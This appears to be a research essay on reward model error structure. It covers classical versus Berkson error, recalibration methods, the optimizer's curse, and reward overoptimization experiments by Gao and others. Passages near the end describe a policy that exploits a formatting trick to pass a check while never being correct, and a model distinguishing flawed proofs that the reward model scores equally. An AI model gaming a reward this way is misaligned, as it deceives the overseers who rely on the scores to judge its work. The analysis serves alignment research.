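A reward model that predicts ratings on a five-point scale meets this condition if the gold scores are careful ratings on the same scale. Bradley–Terry scores are harder to match because their unit is the log-odds of a preference. The developer can have a large panel vote on pairs of answers, convert each vote share p into ln(p/(1 − p)), and compare the result with the gap in scores. True value then means the strength of the panel's preference. For it to mean something else, such as the chance that an answer is correct, the developer needs absolute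 judgments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that these are more subjective than preferences and harder to collect.

Two common ways of matching the scales make the test useless. If the developer divides the reward model's scores and the gold scores by their standard deviations, both slopes equal the correlation, so every imperfect reward model appears to have mixed error. If the developer rescales the reward model's scores to best predict the gold scores, the value-on-score slope is always 1, whatever the type of error.

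When the score and true value have no common unit, the shape of the relationship between them can still help tell the models apart. Under Berkson error, average true value rises in a straight line with the score, whatever the units. Under classical error, the average score rises in a straight line with true value, but average true value at a given score can follow a curve. If the variables are normally distributed, both relationships are straight lines, so only the scale distinguishes the models.

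### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives an output's proxy score, then its gold score, both on the same 100-point scale.

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49, 50 | 53, 48 | 57, 56 | 61, 54 | 55, 52 |
| B | 54, 56 | 58, 58 | 62, 62 | 66, 64 | 60, 60 |
| C | 59, 64 | 63, 72 | 67, 66 | 71, 70 | 65, 68 |

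Suppose the developer first pools all twelve outputs. The proxy and gold scores both average 60. The squared deviations from 60 add up to 440 for the proxy scores and 632 for the gold scores, and the products of the two deviations add up to 440. The value-on-score slope is 440/440, or 1, and the score-on-value slope is 440/632, or 0.70. This looks like Berkson error, so the developer would use the proxy scores without correcting them.

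Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so the developer should measure each answer's deviation from the average for its prompt. The squared deviations then add up to 240 for the proxy scores and 120 for the gold scores, and the products of the proxy and gold deviations add up to 120. The value-on-score slope is now 0.5 and the score-on-value slope is 1, which is the pattern of classical error.

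The within-prompt slope predicts the gold scores of selected outputs better than the pooled slope does. The highest-scoring outputs for the three prompts have an average reward model score of 66. The pooled slope implies that their average gold score is also 66, while the within-prompt slope implies 60 + 0.5 × 6, or 63. The actual average is 62.7. The pooled slope doesn't reveal the problem because the differences in reward model score are too large between answers to the same prompt and too small between prompts, and these errors cancel when the data are pooled.

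Twelve outputs are far too few for a real test. With Berkson error and a correlation of 0.707, the slope of value on score has a standard error of about 1/√n for n independent outputs, or 0.03 for 1,000. Subtracting the prompt averages reduces the effective number of independent outputs by one per prompt. So 1,000 gold scores are equivalent to about 900 independent outputs if they cover 100 prompts with ten outputs each, but only 500 if they cover 500 prompts with two outputs each.

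### Differences between prompts in real data

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar discrepancy in real scores. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and each answer had a reference label between 0 and 1. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in scores and 81 percent of the variance in labels. Choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt improved on random choice by 21 percent as much as choosing the answer with the highest label would have.

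Landesberg reports that, within prompts, the score rises by 0.18 for each point of the label. The other slopes can be calculated from the published correlations and variance shares. For each point of score, the label rises by about 0.40 within prompts, about 0.97 for prompt averages, and about 0.82 for all answers pooled. A developer who looked only at the pooled data could conclude that the scores need to shrink slightly, but the score differences between answers to the same prompt, which decide a best-of-four choice, need to shrink by more than half.

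Both within-prompt slopes are below 1, which suggests mixed error. That conclusion is tentative because the labels also contain errors, and a point may not mean the same on both scales even though both run from 0 to 1.

Some of the error came from coarse scores. The judge used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score about two-thirds of the time. Landesberg also had the judge compare pairs of answers directly, and on 3,662 pairs with equal scores but different labels, it agreed with the labels 78.5 percent of the time. The judge could therefore detect differences that its scores left out. In the mixed model, these differences belong to the blind spot B, although asking the judge a better question could recover some of them.

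The same problem appeared with other judges. Landesberg tested five on 500 prompts, and for each, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation. The two correlations were 0.87 and 0.70 for the best judge, GPT-5.2, and 0.31 and 0.23 for the worst, Llama-3.3-70B. On a set of mathematics problems, where only 30 percent of the variance in correctness was between prompts, they were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30.

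The choice of answers also affects the results. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main data set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the original answers. Testing on outputs from the model that the developer will optimize avoids this inflation. But Wen and colleagues found that sampling test answers from that model didn't consistently make accuracy a better predictor of optimization results. The quality of the compared answers mattered more than which model wrote them.

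### Score bands and the highest scores

A slope summarizes the whole range of scores, but selection mainly uses the highest ones. In the earlier example of ten faulty outputs among 10,000, the value-on-score slope is 0.91 and the score-on-value slope is 1. A developer would conclude that the score has a little classical error and needs a 9 percent discount, but the ten faulty outputs have the ten highest scores. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time, and the score would then look perfect.

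A plot of the average gold score in each band of proxy scores can reveal such problems. If the proxy score is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The reward model that overvalued detail had a value-on-score slope of exactly 1, but its points would fall well below the diagonal at the highest proxy scores. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools, describes a similar check. A judge scores each step of a task from 0 to 3, and the researchers calculate how often the whole task succeeds at each score, separately for each type of step. If steps scored 2 lead to success about as often as steps scored 3, the score of 2 understates the value of those steps.

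The top band usually contains few outputs. A random sample of 1,000 outputs has only ten in the top 1 percent. If true values scatter around the score with a standard deviation of 0.71, as in the best-of-100 example, the average gold score of those ten has a standard error of 0.22. Reducing that to 0.05 takes about 200 outputs from the top band. Even 200 would have only an 18 percent chance of including a disaster that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

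Proxy scores take little compute, so the developer can score a very large pool of outputs, then get gold scores for many of the highest-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. Selecting by proxy score doesn't distort the averages in the bands, because it leaves the distribution of true value at each score unchanged. The slope of true value on score also stays the same if the relationship is linear.

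Oversampling extreme scores changes the score-on-value slope. Suppose that a classical score has a value-on-score slope of 0.5 and a score-on-value slope of 1, and the developer samples so many extreme scores that the variance of the scores doubles. The score-on-value slope rises from 1 to 1.33, and the classical pattern disappears. To correct this, the developer can weight each output by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample.

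A separate check tests whether the difference between score and true value has the same spread in every band of scores, as it should under Berkson error, or in every band of true values, as it should under classical error. If the variables are normal, both conditions hold under either model, so passing the check doesn't identify the model. Failing it shows where the score is less trustworthy than its average suggests.

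Uneven spread is common in other fields. Muff and colleagues analysed inbreeding in 26 populations of Swiss ibex, with genetic estimates that were more precise for some populations than others. When they allowed for each population's error variance, the estimated effect of inbreeding on population growth doubled from −0.91 to −1.84, though both estimates were very uncertain. A reward model's developer could compare the spread between short and long answers, or between kinds of prompt.

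### Noise in the gold score

Gold scores contain errors too. Suppose the developer observes G = V + E, where the noise E averages zero and is independent of both V and U. The noise doesn't change the covariance with the proxy score, so the value-on-score slope stays the same. The score-on-value slope falls, because its denominator is now Var(V) + Var(E).

The noise therefore makes classical error look mixed. If V has variance 1 and E has variance 0.25, the slope of a classical score on value drops from 1 to 0.8. Berkson error still looks like Berkson error, because the slope of value on score stays at 1 and the slope of score on value was already below 1.

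The distortion is larger within prompts because the true differences there are smaller. In Landesberg's data, only 19 percent of the label variance lay within prompts. If independent noise made up 5 percent of the total variance, it would make up about a quarter of the variance within prompts.

The developer can correct for this noise by collecting two independent gold scores, G₁ and G₂, for each output. Their errors are unrelated, so Cov(G₁, G₂) equals Var(V), and Cov(U, G₁)/Cov(G₁, G₂) gives the slope of score on value without the distortion. In medicine, Muff and colleagues could estimate the size of the error in the Framingham heart study's blood pressure readings because its researchers had measured each man at two examinations. For reward models, the second rating should come from a different person, since one rater may make the same mistake twice.

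Repeated ratings don't help if the gold score and the proxy score share a bias. Suppose both equal V + S, where V is the true value, with variance 1, and S is an independent preference for confident answers, with variance 0.5. The scores agree perfectly and both slopes are 1, but the slope of true value on the proxy score is 0.67. The gold scores should therefore come from a process unlikely to share the reward model's biases. Raters who check each claim against sources would be a better choice than the raters who supplied the training data.

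### What published data show

Non-exhaustive searches up to October 2026 found no study that runs both regressions on a reward model's scores. Landesberg's paper comes closest, because a reader can calculate the missing slope from its figures.

Wen and colleagues tested a prediction of classical error less directly. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn supplied the gold scores while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For best-of-n, each model chose among 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts. They then divided the rise in gold score from optimizing for the proxy by the rise from optimizing for the gold score itself. The correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning without a KL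 penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

They also compared these results with the link they had derived from normal classical error. Under that model, the earlier formula for accuracy gives a reliability of sin²(π(a − ½)) at an accuracy of a. This is 0.35 at 70 percent accuracy and 0.65 at 80 percent, so true value should rise by 35 to 65 percent as much as the proxy score. The predicted relationship was almost a straight line, but some of the observed pairs lay well away from it.

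Two sets of proxies were tested, all with accuracies of roughly 70 to 80 percent. The gold score showed barely any sign of falling under harder selection when it came from the model trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when it came from a model trained with 15 percent of its labels reversed. Neither normally distributed classical error nor a score calibrated within each prompt can produce such a fall, so both simple models fail for those pairs of proxy and gold model.

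The comparison with the predicted line is less informative, because Wen and colleagues normalized the scores before estimating the ratio of true to proxy reward. If this gave both scores the same standard deviation, the normal model and Berkson error both predict a ratio equal to the correlation, which is 0.59 at 70 percent accuracy and 0.81 at 80 percent. The gold scores also came from a trained model, which has its own errors. A proxy can't predict those errors, so they act like a blind spot, and we should expect mixed error even where the gold score never fell.

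Later work also found that accuracy is a weak guide to the trained model's performance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking mistakes do no harm in reinforcement learning, and some help. Accuracy measures that accounted for the harm of each mistake usually predicted performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

Most published calibration results, such as those of Thies and colleagues, concern preferences, so they don't test what the two slopes test. *WildReward* reports that the gap between two scores reliably identified the comparisons most likely to be wrong, which supports sending close comparisons to a human. Wen and colleagues also computed the expected calibration error of their proxies' preference probabilities and found no significant correlation between it and the results of optimization.

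*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closer to a test of absolute scores. It grouped ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The expected calibration error was 26.7 percent for an ordinary language model, 10.6 percent for a reward model that predicts a probability for each grade, and 5.2 percent for a version with additional training. These figures don't show whether high scores were too high or too low.

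An average over many kinds of prompt can also hide differences in error between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out that the same score may correspond to different probabilities of good quality for a coding question and a creative writing prompt. A developer with enough gold scores should therefore estimate the within-prompt slopes separately for each kind of task.

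## Recalibrating a score so that it can be taken at face value

A developer who finds that high scores overstate true value can correct the scores instead of discarding them. The correction replaces each score u with the average true value of the outputs that receive it:

m(u) = E[V | U = u].

The new score m(U) is calibrated, whatever kind of error U contained. The proof averages V first at each value of U and then over all outputs that share the same m(U):

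E[V | m(U)] = E[E[V | U] | m(U)] = m(U).

### Finding the correction

If true values and classical noise are both normal, the correction is the discount derived earlier:

m(u) = λu + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ is the reliability and μ is the average true value. Psychologists call this Kelley's formula, after Truman Kelley, who applied it to educational tests in the 1920s. If ratings average 3 and have a reliability of 0.6, a rating of 4.5 becomes 3.9 and a rating of 1.5 becomes 2.1.

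When the error is pure noise that changes with each measurement, a developer can estimate the reliability without any gold scores. For a language model judge, this means sampling two verdicts on each answer and dividing their covariance by the variance of a single verdict. This calculation counts mistakes that the judge makes both times as true value, so the discount is too small if the judge has consistent biases.

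In other cases the developer needs outputs with both a proxy score and a gold score, and fits a curve to them. A common method is isotonic regression, which finds the curve closest to the gold scores that never falls as the proxy score rises. It sorts the outputs by proxy score, and wherever a group has a lower average gold score than the group below it, it merges the two and gives both the combined average. For example, gold scores of 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4, in order of proxy score, become 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5.

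Isotonic regression assumes little about the shape of the curve, but it can fit noise. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that the method overfitted when the judges' combined scores took only a few distinct values. The paper recommends beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve with a few parameters. When labels are scarce, it falls back on Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with only two parameters.

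### Why the result is calibrated but not fully Berkson

After the correction, the remaining error V − m(U) averages zero at every score, but outside the normal case its spread can still change with the score. For example, if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, the error has a variance of 0.25 at a calibrated score of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9.

A calibrated average can therefore give wrong estimates of quantities other than averages. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language model judges with workers who rated AI outputs for their occupations. Isotonic calibration reduced the average bias to 0.003 or less for every judge with nearly complete data. But using the share of calibrated scores of 7 or more to estimate the share of ratings of 7 or more gave a median error of 10.7 percentage points. The calibrated scores were averages, which vary less than individual ratings, so too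 few of them reached the cutoff. Calibrating the probability of a rating of 7 or more reduced the error in the overall share to at most 0.1 points. A constant that ignored the judge did about as well, so the small error doesn't show that the judge's scores were informative.

A developer who worries mainly about rare disasters should likewise calibrate the probability of a disaster.

### Regression calibration in epidemiology

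Epidemiologists have long used the same correction, which they call regression calibration. They estimate each person's true exposure from an imperfect measurement and other characteristics, then use the estimate in place of the measurement when they study a disease. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* attributes the method's success to the estimate having Berkson error, although a conditional average is only guaranteed to be calibrated.

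According to the paper, the calibration equation and the disease model should normally include the same characteristics. In its study of potassium and high blood pressure, the calibration equation included whether people took dietary supplements. When the disease model also included supplement use, a 20 percent increase in potassium intake was associated with an odds ratio of 0.76 for high blood pressure. When the researchers left supplement use out of the disease model, the odds ratio rose to 0.90 and the association was no longer statistically significant.

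A similar mistake is easy to make when comparing AI systems. Suppose that system A's answers are worth 1 on average and system B's are worth 0, and that a judge adds independent noise, leaving its scores with a reliability of one half. Over thousands of answers the noise averages out, so the raw scores show the correct difference of 1. If a developer applies one normal correction fitted to all the answers, the difference shrinks to 0.5. The corrected score is right on average across all answers with a given raw score, but it is too low for system A's and too high for system B's, because A's answers with that score are better on average.

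*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models using three language model judges. The judges were stricter than human experts, so the researchers used 300 expert scores to fit an isotonic correction for each judge. The corrections raised the scores, improved agreement between judges, and reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 29 to 13 percent. Some of that reduction could be the same excessive shrinkage. To check, the researchers would have to compare corrected scores with expert scores separately for each model.

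The correction is also an estimate with its own uncertainty. In the potassium study, the usual standard error was 0.59, but it rose to 0.66 once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the calibration equation. The difference would be larger with less validation data.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts arrived at the same conversion by asking why projects so often disappoint the executives who choose them. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse ranks options by their average true value given the estimates. When each estimate is informative only about its own option, this average is m(u).

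In the earlier example, three options were all worth zero, the noise in each estimate had a standard deviation of 1, and the average disappointment was 0.85. A decision maker who correctly believed, as a prior, that all three options were worth zero would ignore the estimates, expect a value of zero and not be disappointed. One whose prior assumed that true values varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1 would halve each estimate and still be disappointed by 0.42 on average.

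A decision maker can also estimate the prior from the options themselves. Statisticians call this hierarchical modelling. The statistician Andrew Gelman has noted that Smith and Winkler's paper overlaps heavily with one he co-wrote a year later, and that both use hierarchical Bayesian methods.

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a good test in which ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of the number inside. The first label, 50, is exact. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference between them to the true number. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

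The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the estimated reliability is 0.07. The box labelled 60 should then contain about 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or 49.4 coins. The exact box is therefore the better choice, even though five of the noisy labels, including the 60, are above 50. The nine noisy boxes actually contained 45 coins each.

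### When the correction changes the choice

Correcting every score with the same increasing function m doesn't change the order of the outputs, so best-of-n still picks the same output, but with a corrected score. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 ways of calibrating language model judges. Fourteen significantly reduced the judges' error, but the median rank correlation with human judgments was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

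A correction that is an increasing function of the score can still affect reinforcement learning, which responds to the size of the gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by λ has the same effect as raising the KL penalty from β to β/λ.

Recalibrating can change which option is chosen when scores differ in reliability, as the labels on the boxes do, or when m falls as the score rises. If a developer doesn't know which scores are unreliable, differences in reliability can make m fall. Neyman illustrates this with health trials of programmes whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, but the policymaker doesn't know which are which. A result of 2.5 implies an expected quality of 0.64, while a result of 4.5 implies only 0.52, because it almost certainly came from one of the noisier trials. The expected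 quality doesn't exceed 0.64 again until the result reaches about 6.4.

In a more realistic version, the amount of noise varies between trials according to a log-normal distribution, and most trials have noise between 1 and 3. A result of about 2.8 then implies the highest quality, 0.57, which is roughly the 72nd percentile of all programmes. Above 2.8, the implied quality falls because higher results are more likely to come from extremely noisy trials, and it never rises again because there is no limit to how noisy a trial can be. This is the heavy-tailed error of Theorem 5, shown here through its effect on individual scores. A policymaker who knew this relationship would choose the programme with a result near 2.8 over one with a result of 8.

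Choosing outputs by m instead of the raw score can raise their average true value. With the reward model that overvalued detail, an output with a score of z had a true value of z − 0.3(z² − 1), which is highest at a score of about 1.7. Choosing the highest raw score from n outputs gives an average true value of 1.04 for n = 16, 0.87 for n = 100 and 0.35 for n = 1,000. Choosing the highest m(z) from 100 outputs gives 1.13. In the flattery example, the correction ranks answers that correct the user above answers that agree, which raises the average true value of best-of-4 from 0.06 to 0.94.

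Isotonic regression can't make either of these improvements, because it never allows the curve to fall. It would give all the most detailed answers the same corrected score, so the developer would have to choose among them arbitrarily. A developer should therefore plot the averages in each score band before fitting an increasing curve.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, connect the shape of the curve to the number of samples. Let Q(q) be the average true value of outputs at percentile rank q among the answers to a prompt. The gain from drawing one more sample after n is

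∫ qⁿ(1 − q) dQ(q).

The factor qⁿ(1 − q) is the probability that the best of the first n samples ranks below q and the next sample ranks above q. When that happens, the new sample replaces the old winner, and the average true value changes by the amount Q rises or falls between their ranks. Extra samples can therefore lower the average true value only if Q falls somewhere. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of scores 47 percent of the time, so a fall confined to that region is enough to affect the average noticeably.

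They looked for such falls in public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the same set of programming problems, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. With the reward model Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing one at random.

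Gui and colleagues dealt with these failures by limiting n. They chose the limit using half the data and tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, correctness rose by 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32, and over all 65 it rose by 0.85 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the top of the curve at predicting where a limit would help. The curve also shows which values of n are risky, though only up to the number of answers in the data.

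A calibration curve applies only to scores computed in exactly the same way as those used to fit it. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues used a reward model to score the same answers with and without the questions. The highest-scoring 1 percent of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average when the questions were included, and 3.1 points less often when they were left out. Replacing the question with a mask didn't cause this reversal, so the change in the prompt's format may have contributed to it.

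### Whether Bayesian reasoning is enough

A developer without enough gold scores to fit m has to calculate it from assumptions about true values and errors. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, once claimed that this kind of Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional Goodhart. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, arguing that the solution is calibration, which Bayesian reasoning doesn't guarantee.

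Demski's standard is that nobody should be able to improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. A Bayesian's estimates always meet this standard if the prior is taken as correct. In practice they may not meet it, even after unlimited data, unless the prior includes the truth among its possibilities, which Demski calls the realizability assumption.

In the earlier example of a wrong prior, the policymaker assumed a quality variance of 1 when it was really 1/4. More data won't help a policymaker who considers only variances of 1 and 4. The trial results will fit 1 better than 4, so the policymaker will become more confident in the wrong correction. Anyone who compared past estimates with later outcomes would notice that the estimates were consistently off and correct them, even without a theory of where the errors came from. This is why Demski thinks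 calibration does a lot to counter regressional Goodhart, at least for values that come up often.

Demski also doubts that a broad prior makes strong optimization safe. Averaging several imperfect proxies gives another imperfect proxy. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to three value functions, one of which is right. An output that gains 2 on each of the wrong functions and loses 3 on the right one still raises the average. The true function is sure to influence the result only if it has more than half the weight. One reply to the essay says that designers can limit such losses if they know that value is fragile and make a severe loss on any important feature outweigh gains on the others. But the developer would have to get this further knowledge about value from somewhere.

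A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, later worked out that if an agent knows the correct distribution of true values given the proxy, it can choose the action with the highest expected true value, and on average the action will be worth what the agent expected. The team doubted that a real agent could know this distribution. The best actions tend to be far from those for which designers have data, so estimates of their value depend heavily on the prior. The exact calculation is also usually too large to perform.

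The agent must then maximize an estimate of m, which is itself a proxy with errors. The team called this a second-level Goodhart's law. They hoped that a Bayesian correction would still leave a smaller gap than the raw proxy does, but didn't expect further layers of Bayesian reasoning to help.

The second-level effect can be large when the correction changes the choice. Suppose a developer sorts outputs into 20 types that are equally good, and estimates the average true value of each from ten gold scores. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.22, as in the earlier example of a top score band, the type with the highest estimate will seem about 0.4 better than it is. Shrinking the 20 estimates towards their common average would remove most of this overstatement. A single increasing curve avoids the problem in best-of-n, because errors in its height don't affect which output is chosen.

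### Results with real graders

Recalibration works best for estimating the average quality of a whole system. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used isotonic regression to map a cheap judge's scores to GPT-5's labels, with an optional adjustment for features such as length. They tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a language model system. With labels for 5 percent of the data, the corrected scores ranked pairs of systems correctly 99 percent of the time, at one-fourteenth of the cost.

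The correction was also necessary for valid confidence intervals. Nominal 95 percent intervals based on raw scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while those based on corrected scores contained it about 95 percent of the time, provided they allowed for uncertainty in the fitted curve. With 5 percent of the data labelled, that uncertainty made up about 90 percent of the total variance, so scoring more outputs with the cheap judge would have narrowed the intervals much less than collecting more labels.

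*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) recalibrated a reward model separately for each of 1,394 people who had rated answers from 0 to 100. It fitted a straight line from the model's score to each person's ratings, then shrank the line's slope and offset towards the population average. The shrinkage used the same kind of weight as Kelley's formula: the variance of real differences between people divided by the sum of that variance and the estimation error.

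The typical prediction error was 27.1 points without calibration, 25.5 with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 after shrinkage. The model's accuracy on pairs of answers was 68.3 percent with either the shared line or the shrunken ones. Most of the gain over the shared line came from learning how generous each person was, and that part remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. On a different rating task, the method made predictions worse for two of three reward models built on Llama-type models.

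Raj also tried the correction in reinforcement learning. Training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1, while training on the corrected reward did not collapse. This is a single trial, but it fits the expectation that recalibration matters more when training uses the size of the scores.

Better estimates don't always lead to better decisions. Hu and Tang's shrinkage made the measured gains of rewritten instructions much more accurate, so they also tried accepting a rewrite only if its estimated true gain was positive. Over complete runs, this rule did no better than accepting every rewrite with a higher raw score. One possible reason, they suggest, is that luck usually inflates the current instruction's score, so the raw-score rule already requires a rewrite to beat an inflated score.

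A simpler way to correct a loop's final report was to score the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. Because these questions played no part in selection, the average bias disappeared. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so the method suits a developer who reports many runs better than one who must judge a single run.

Fresh labels can also reveal when an old correction no longer applies. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their curve to answers from a base system, then checked it on a small labelled sample from each of the other systems. The curve worked for three of them, including one that used a stronger model. For a system instructed to be unhelpful, the average label was 0.31 lower than the average corrected score.

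## Whether the error structure survives optimization

Classical and Berkson error both describe a score on a particular pool of outputs. A developer measures the error on the reference distribution, which optimization then changes. Selection based only on the score leaves the distribution of true values at each score unchanged. Reinforcement learning can change it by producing outputs that the reference model almost never wrote, or by favouring some outputs over others with the same score.

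### What a pass means in another pool

Suppose an automatic check passes 95 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If 10 percent of a pool of 1,000 answers are correct, 95 correct answers and 45 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes has a 68 percent chance of being correct. If only 1 percent are correct, 9.5 correct answers and 49.5 wrong ones pass on average, and the chance falls to 16 percent, even though the check's error rates are the same.

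The error rates describe the score at a given true value, as classical error does, while the share of correct answers among those that pass describes the true value at a given score, as Berkson error does. Changing how common correct answers are alters that share but not the error rates.

Selection by score has the opposite effect. If the developer keeps only the answers from the first pool that passed the check, 68 percent of them are correct, as before. But all the remaining wrong answers have passed, so the check's error rate on wrong answers rises from 5 to 100 percent.

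The same thing happens with numerical scores. If true values average zero and a classical score has a reliability of one half, the developer should halve each score to estimate the true value. On harder prompts, where true values average −2 with the same spread and noise, a score of 2 implies a true value of 0 instead of 1, and halving gives an estimate that is too high by 1 at every score. If training had instead raised every output's true value by 2, halving would give an estimate that is too low by 1.

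### Choosing among outputs with the same score

Suppose one of the 45 wrong answers that pass in the first pool uses a formatting trick that always fools the check. A language model that always uses this trick passes every time and is never correct. Another model that reproduces the reference model's passing answers, in their original proportions, also passes every time and so gets the same score, but it is correct 68 percent of the time.

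A KL penalty can distinguish the two models, because the first has a divergence of 6.9 from the reference and the second only 2.0. This is why the exact optimum of the penalized objective preserves the true values at each score. Real training may not reach that optimum, and a trick may be easier to learn than giving correct answers.

A stronger form of calibration would survive even this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a score that equals each output's expected true value given all the preference data T. Let π_i be the probability that a policy chooses output i, and J the output it chooses. If the policy knows nothing about true values beyond T, then

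E[V_J] = E[Σ π_i · E[V_i | T]] = E[U_J].

The average true value still equals the average score, whether or not the policy favours rare outputs and however it breaks ties. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it only averages over all the outputs that share a score.

The stronger condition is hard to meet. Calculating each expected value requires the right prior, which is the difficulty Demski raised about Bayesian corrections. A language model may also have information that the reward model lacks. If it can detect a gap in its own proof and the reward model can't, it can distinguish between two proofs with the same score.

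### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

The foundational experiment on this question comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Its gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, and always marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

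The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the change in gold score since the start, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

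The formulas also show how far a developer can optimize past the peak before the gold score falls back to its starting level. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns at about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For any run that stopped earlier, these values are extrapolations.

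Larger proxies had a smaller β and so lost less of the gain. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a language model with 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it affected the gold score much as early stopping would. According to the paper, this last result may depend heavily on the training settings.

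Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in those data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

In best-of-n, outputs can be "unlike the training data" only by being rare. Every output came from the original language model, and selection used only the score, so the proxy must already have been wrong about the highest-scoring reference outputs. With n = 1,000, the winner usually comes from the top 0.2 percent of scores, and an ordinary test sample contains very few outputs that score this high.

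### What a falling gold score rules out

Suppose the gold score equals true value and selection favours higher proxy scores, using no other information. If the proxy score is calibrated within each prompt, the average true value of the selected responses equals their average proxy score, so both must rise together. A fall in the average gold score while the average proxy score rises therefore contradicts Berkson error.

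Under classical error, the average true value of selected outputs can fall as optimization gets stronger, but not below its level before optimization. This is because a higher true value never reduces an output's chance of selection, however heavy the tail of the error.

The shape of the error distribution affects whether the gold score can peak and then fall. Among outputs with a score of u, the density of true values is proportional to f_V(v) · f_X(u − v), where f_V and f_X are the densities of the true value V and the error X. If the logarithm of f_X is concave, as it is for normal and exponential errors, raising u shifts this density towards higher true values, so harder selection never lowers the average true value.

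Other light-tailed errors can cause a temporary fall, as in the earlier example where one output in a thousand had a score 10 points too high. Such a fall must eventually reverse if true value has no upper bound (Theorem 6).

| Average true value under harder selection by score | Calibrated score | Classical error, log-concave | Classical error, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never falls | Always | Always | Possible |
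| Rises, then falls towards its starting level | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Falls below its starting level | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The table applies directly to best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, a fall could also happen because training led to new outputs or favoured the worse ones at a given score, even if the score was calibrated on the reference distribution.

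*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant offset can't explain a fall either, because it doesn't change the ranking.

Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores in open reward models, and their Theorem 4 implies that light-tailed, independent error shouldn't cause a lasting fall. They therefore attribute the fall to dependence between error and true value. Outputs with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. For instance, padding an answer with confident false details could raise the error and lower the true value.

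They also mention that a better search might find heavy-tailed scores in open reward models after all, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack. Under best-of-n, heavy tails alone could explain a gold score that returns to its starting level, but a drop below that level would require dependence between the error and the gold score.

### Experiments on newer systems

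*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold score, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these data don't establish the exact shape of the decline.

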